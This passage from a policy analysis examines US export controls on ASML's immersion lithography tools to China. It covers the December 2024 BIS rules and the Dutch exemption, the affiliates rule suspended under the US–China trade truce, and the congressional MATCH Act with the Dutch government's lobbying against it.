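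BIS released two rules on 2 December. One added 140 organisations to the Entity List and changed 14 existing entries (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). The other, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), created two new FDPRs, which divide ASML's immersion range between them.

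The first is a countrywide control on certain advanced chipmaking equipment. It applies when the exporter knows the tool is going to China, whoever the buyer is. Its lithography category includes machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less, so it covers the NXT:2000i and later models.

The second, the Footnote 5 rule, covers a much longer list of equipment, including the 1970i and 1980i, but only if the exporter knows or has reason to know that a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List is involved. BIS marks companies this way for their part in China's efforts to make advanced chips. It marked nine of the new additions and seven companies already on the list, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). The other listings did not extend US law to more foreign-made tools in this way.

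For both rules, BIS told exporters to treat a single chip inside a tool as a warning that the rule applied. It also cut the de minimis threshold to zero for covered tools that contain an American chip.

BIS then exempted exports from listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The table shows two shipments to the same Chinese factory under the countrywide rule. We assume that Singapore has no equivalent control, since one would also remove the US requirement.

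| Test | NXT:2000i sent from the Netherlands by ASML | Advanced etching machine sent from Singapore by a local company |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a covered type of tool? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it contain a chip made with US technology? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it going to China? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the exporter in an exempt country? | Yes | No |
| Does it need a US licence? | No | Yes |
| Does it need a Dutch licence? | Yes | No |

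The exemption depends on both who sends the shipment and where it starts. ASML, a Dutch company, would need only a Dutch licence to send an NXT:1980Di from the Netherlands to a Footnote 5 factory, but it would need an American licence to send the same machine from Singapore. A Chinese-owned exporter could not use the exemption even from the Netherlands.

Neither FDPR reached the labour of Dutch engineers, but other parts of the package dealt with servicing. BIS told suppliers to investigate before servicing a tool that had an unclear licence history or had been altered after delivery for more advanced work. It also warned them to treat physically connected buildings as one factory unless they could show otherwise, which made it harder for a Chinese chipmaker to order tools for an ordinary production line and use them on an advanced one next door. A new exception let suppliers send one listed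 company older equipment for making ordinary chips, but did not cover repairs to the advanced machines already there.

ASML said the new listings could affect its immersion sales to those factories only if the Dutch authorities made "a similar security assessment". It left unchanged its 2025 forecast, which put China at about 20% of sales.

### Why the administration stopped short

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended the exemption, telling reporters that "we need our allies on board" so that the controls would be "as comprehensive and effective as possible", according to Bits&Chips' *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*. Assistant Secretary Thea Kendler said the rules should constrain China's ability to make the most advanced chips "without unduly interfering with the continuing trade of technology".

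The text of the rule gives a more legal reason. The exempt governments belonged to multilateral export control groups and had "the authority to control key SME items of concern", meaning semiconductor manufacturing equipment. But although the Dutch already required licences for the relevant immersion scanners, they had not promised to refuse licences for the factories that BIS had just listed. BIS had also justified the new FDPRs by observing that Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology, which was equally true of ASML's scanners and tools made in Singapore.

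It is uncertain how firm the bargain with the allies was. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), The Asia Group described the exemption as an exchange and expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce related controls within days or weeks. Days before the rule came out, Hawkins reported that it was unclear whether either country would restrict the newly listed companies.

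John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, attacked the package three days after its release. He wrote in *Letter to Commerce Secretary on Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024) that there was "no national security justification for these loopholes" and suggested that the chip industry had too much influence over BIS. He also complained that SMIC could still get American technology despite being on the Entity List, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* (2024).

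In October 2025 his committee, the House Select Committee on China, reported in *Selling the Forges of the Future* that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion in 2024 with the five leading American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022. According to Quartz, lawmakers blamed inconsistencies between the three countries' rules for foreign companies' sales to Chinese firms that American companies could not supply. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) applied the word "loophole" to immersion machines in particular, and calculated that Chinese buyers took 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024. Nearly all of those sales came before the December rule, so they are evidence of the gap between American and allied rules that the administration chose to leave to its allies, but they do not show what happened after the rule.

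## The second Trump administration, 2025–2026

According to a Bloomberg report of June 2026, the second Trump administration opened its talks on ASML by threatening to cut the company off from China entirely. This went further than the Biden administration's threats. Its later proposals were narrower and focused on maintaining machines already in China. Neither approach had produced a substantive result by the time of the report.

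### Back to servicing

In February 2025, Bloomberg reported that Trump officials had met Dutch and Japanese counterparts to discuss stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers from maintaining chip equipment in China. Estevez had sought this restriction in 2024 without success. It would have held the two companies to limits that American toolmakers already faced.

A maintenance ban would cost the allies less than a total cutoff, but it is harder for Washington to impose alone. Even if BIS withdrew the December 2024 exemption for Dutch exporters, it could not stop Dutch engineers from making repairs with Dutch parts already in China. The Trump administration needed the Dutch government's consent to stop those repairs, as the Biden administration had.

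In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to head BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, but he warned against a false sense of security because China was catching up quickly. Chinese factories have no EUV machines, so the advanced chips they make for Huawei depend on immersion scanners. Either side of the argument over servicing those scanners could cite his estimate. The low figure suggests that the existing controls were working, but fast growth would suggest that the scanners already in China were enough to get around them.

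In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that BIS had instructions to avoid tough measures against China while trade talks continued.

### A rule suspended for a truce

BIS issued one broad new rule in 2025, the affiliates rule, and its history shows how closely export controls had become tied to trade. The rule, published on 30 September, extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. If a listed chipmaker owned 60% of a separate company that ran a new factory, for example, a supplier would need the same licence to sell to the factory as to the chipmaker. Previously, the chipmaker's listing did not cover the factory unless BIS named it too.

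The rule mattered more for American tools and parts than for ASML's scanners, which the December 2024 exemption still left to Dutch licensing.

China objected to the rule, and on 9 October it announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. Under the new controls, China claimed authority over some foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, much as the United States does with American content under its de minimis rule. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November, and China suspended its October controls for a year.

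Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 23 September 2026 and announced that the one-year truce would be extended to 10 January 2027, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Bessent said the two sides were exploring a larger deal, but complained that China was buying the soybeans it had promised while falling short on other farm goods. The summit in Washington that followed produced a deal on American coal and an agreement to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

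Both governments then implemented the extension. China extended its pause on rare-earth controls by two months, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. BIS moved the end of its own suspension from 9 November to 10 January, which DIGITIMES links to the truce in the headline of *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026).

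The BIS notice changes the date, cites the legal authority for doing so and leaves the public comments on the original rule for later rulemakings. It does not mention China or the truce, and it contains no finding that the affiliates had become less of a risk. If BIS had suspended the rule because of new evidence about Chinese buyers, the notice would have been the natural place to say so.

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer made the connection more openly. On 20 November he said China must send more rare earths, and faster, before Washington would consider an extension past 10 January, according to EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026). He added that Trump and Xi had met without agreeing on an extension. The rule about which Chinese companies can buy American chip tools could therefore come back into force because of a dispute over rare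 earths.

This is good evidence that the administration treats at least some export controls as bargaining terms, but weaker evidence about immersion machines, since the suspended rule concerns buyers and barely affects Dutch scanners. Still, the truce makes any new restriction on those machines riskier for the United States. China could respond to a servicing ban as it did to the affiliates rule, and American manufacturers would run short of rare earths well before the lack of maintenance affected Chinese chipmakers.

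### An EUV machine in China?

The administration was firmer about EUV. In 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked ASML whether an EUV machine might be in China, and ASML denied it. The administration has not disclosed its evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging who is right. ASML has an obvious interest in denying a breach, but it also tracks its machines and would probably notice if one disappeared.

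The implications depend on which kind of machine Lutnick meant. Reuters had reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that had not yet made working chips. A Chinese prototype would suggest that parts and expertise had leaked, whereas a diverted ASML machine would mean that the ban itself, which the first Trump administration had worked hard to secure, had failed.

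David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, defended the EUV ban. The administration has no matching policy for DUV. It has not said which immersion machines China should be able to buy, or how long ASML should keep servicing the ones already installed.

The administration's case for selling AI chips to China does not explain its lack of a DUV policy. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Washington still allows case-by-case sales of H200 processors, which are one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But immersion scanners help Chinese factories make substitutes for those chips, so an official who wanted China to stay dependent on American processors would have a reason to restrict scanners more tightly.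 The trade truce seems a better explanation than any argument about technology, although Dutch resistance also limited what the administration could do.

### What the MATCH Act would take from the president

Through the MATCH Act, Congress would make several of these decisions instead of the administration. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American export controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own restrictions to their companies. The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers (Darroch, 2026, *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*).

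| Decision | Now | Under the MATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whether US rules apply to Dutch exporters | BIS can exempt them, and has | US restrictions follow if the Netherlands does not match US controls in time |
| How to review licence applications | BIS can choose case-by-case review or a presumption of denial | The law sets a policy of denial |
| Whether ASML can service its machines in China | Mostly up to the Dutch government | Barred for Chinese customers |

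The deadline would make an American threat more credible because it would be set by statute. In 2024 Biden's officials threatened the Netherlands and Japan with the FDPR and then exempted both. An ally could reasonably expect the same to happen again if officials had the power to drop the threat.

For the same reason, the president would have less to offer China in negotiations. In Busan, Trump suspended a BIS rule in exchange for rare earths, which a president could not do with an Act of Congress unless the Act allowed it. He would also find it harder to offer the Dutch a compromise, such as continued repairs at factories that make only older chips.

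The timing could cause trouble with China before the restrictions took effect. If the 150 days ran from enactment, a bill signed on 20 December 2026 would give the Netherlands until 19 May 2027. The truce with China expires on 10 January, so Beijing would have to decide whether to renew it after the restrictions had become law but before they took effect.

### The administration's silence, and the Dutch appeals

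The administration had taken no formal position on the bill by June 2026. That month the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington to discuss it with Lutnick, according to Dutch IT Channel's *Minister Sjoerdsma spreekt in Washington over exportrestricties ASML*. It was the second such trip by Dutch ministers in a short time, and Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated afterwards, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In June the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI. According to Darroch, the Dutch government hoped this would persuade Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions.

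Joe Popolo, the US ambassador to the Netherlands, linked the bill to a trade deal with the European Union. His remark suggests that as long as Trump neither supported nor opposed the bill, his officials could point to it in negotiations without having to defend it. This is an inference from one comment, and the administration may simply have been divided or undecided.

In July the bill's supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Their plan covered three export-control measures aimed at China, and Beijing denounced it, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Less than a week later, on 21 July, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) set out the White House's views on the House version of the NDAA. The statement took positions on dozens of provisions, from battleships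 to soldiers' pay, but did not mention chip tools.

That omission is weak evidence of Trump's view, because the statement responded to the House Armed Services Committee's bill, which may not have contained the MATCH Act at that point. The rest of the statement reveals more about how the White House regards limits on its own power. It "strongly opposes" four sections that would restrict decisions about where American forces are based, and it objects to another that would require 60 days' notice before changes to military commands. It supports a bill to give the government more authority over foreign investment. An administration with these preferences would have grounds to dislike the MATCH Act even if it agreed with the act's aim.

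Rob Jetten, Schoof's successor as prime minister, said in September that he had held "many conversations" about the bill with Trump and American politicians and was confident of reaching an agreement that worked for everyone. He argued that the Netherlands already had the strictest export controls in the world on ASML and applied them in a balanced way, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten rekent op oplossing voor dreigende restricties ASML* (2026).

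By late November Jetten sounded less confident. He called the Act "disproportionate" and "unacceptable", and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. He said ASML's machines were one of the few technologies for which both the Americans and the Chinese depended on Europe. His government's immediate goal was to get the Act out of the defence bill, because it saw no chance that Congress would reject the defence bill, according to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ASML bespreken met Trump op G20 in Miami* (2026).

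A president cannot veto part of a bill, so if the Act stays in the NDAA, Trump would have to veto the whole NDAA to stop it. He vetoed the NDAA over other provisions in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. His best chance to change the Act is therefore to bargain with congressional leaders before the final vote.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for including three chip measures, among them the MATCH Act, in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. Another of the three would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. As of that day, Trump had not publicly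 backed the MATCH Act.

As of 7 December, Congress was due to hold the vote later that month, while Republicans still controlled both houses. Sjoerdsma was cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying the administration and Congress in Washington, and said the Netherlands "cannot accept this law coming into effect". Darroch reports that JP Morgan had cut its forecast for ASML's 2028 revenue by 10% the week before, because it expected Chinese sales of the company's less advanced machines to dry up if the Act became law.
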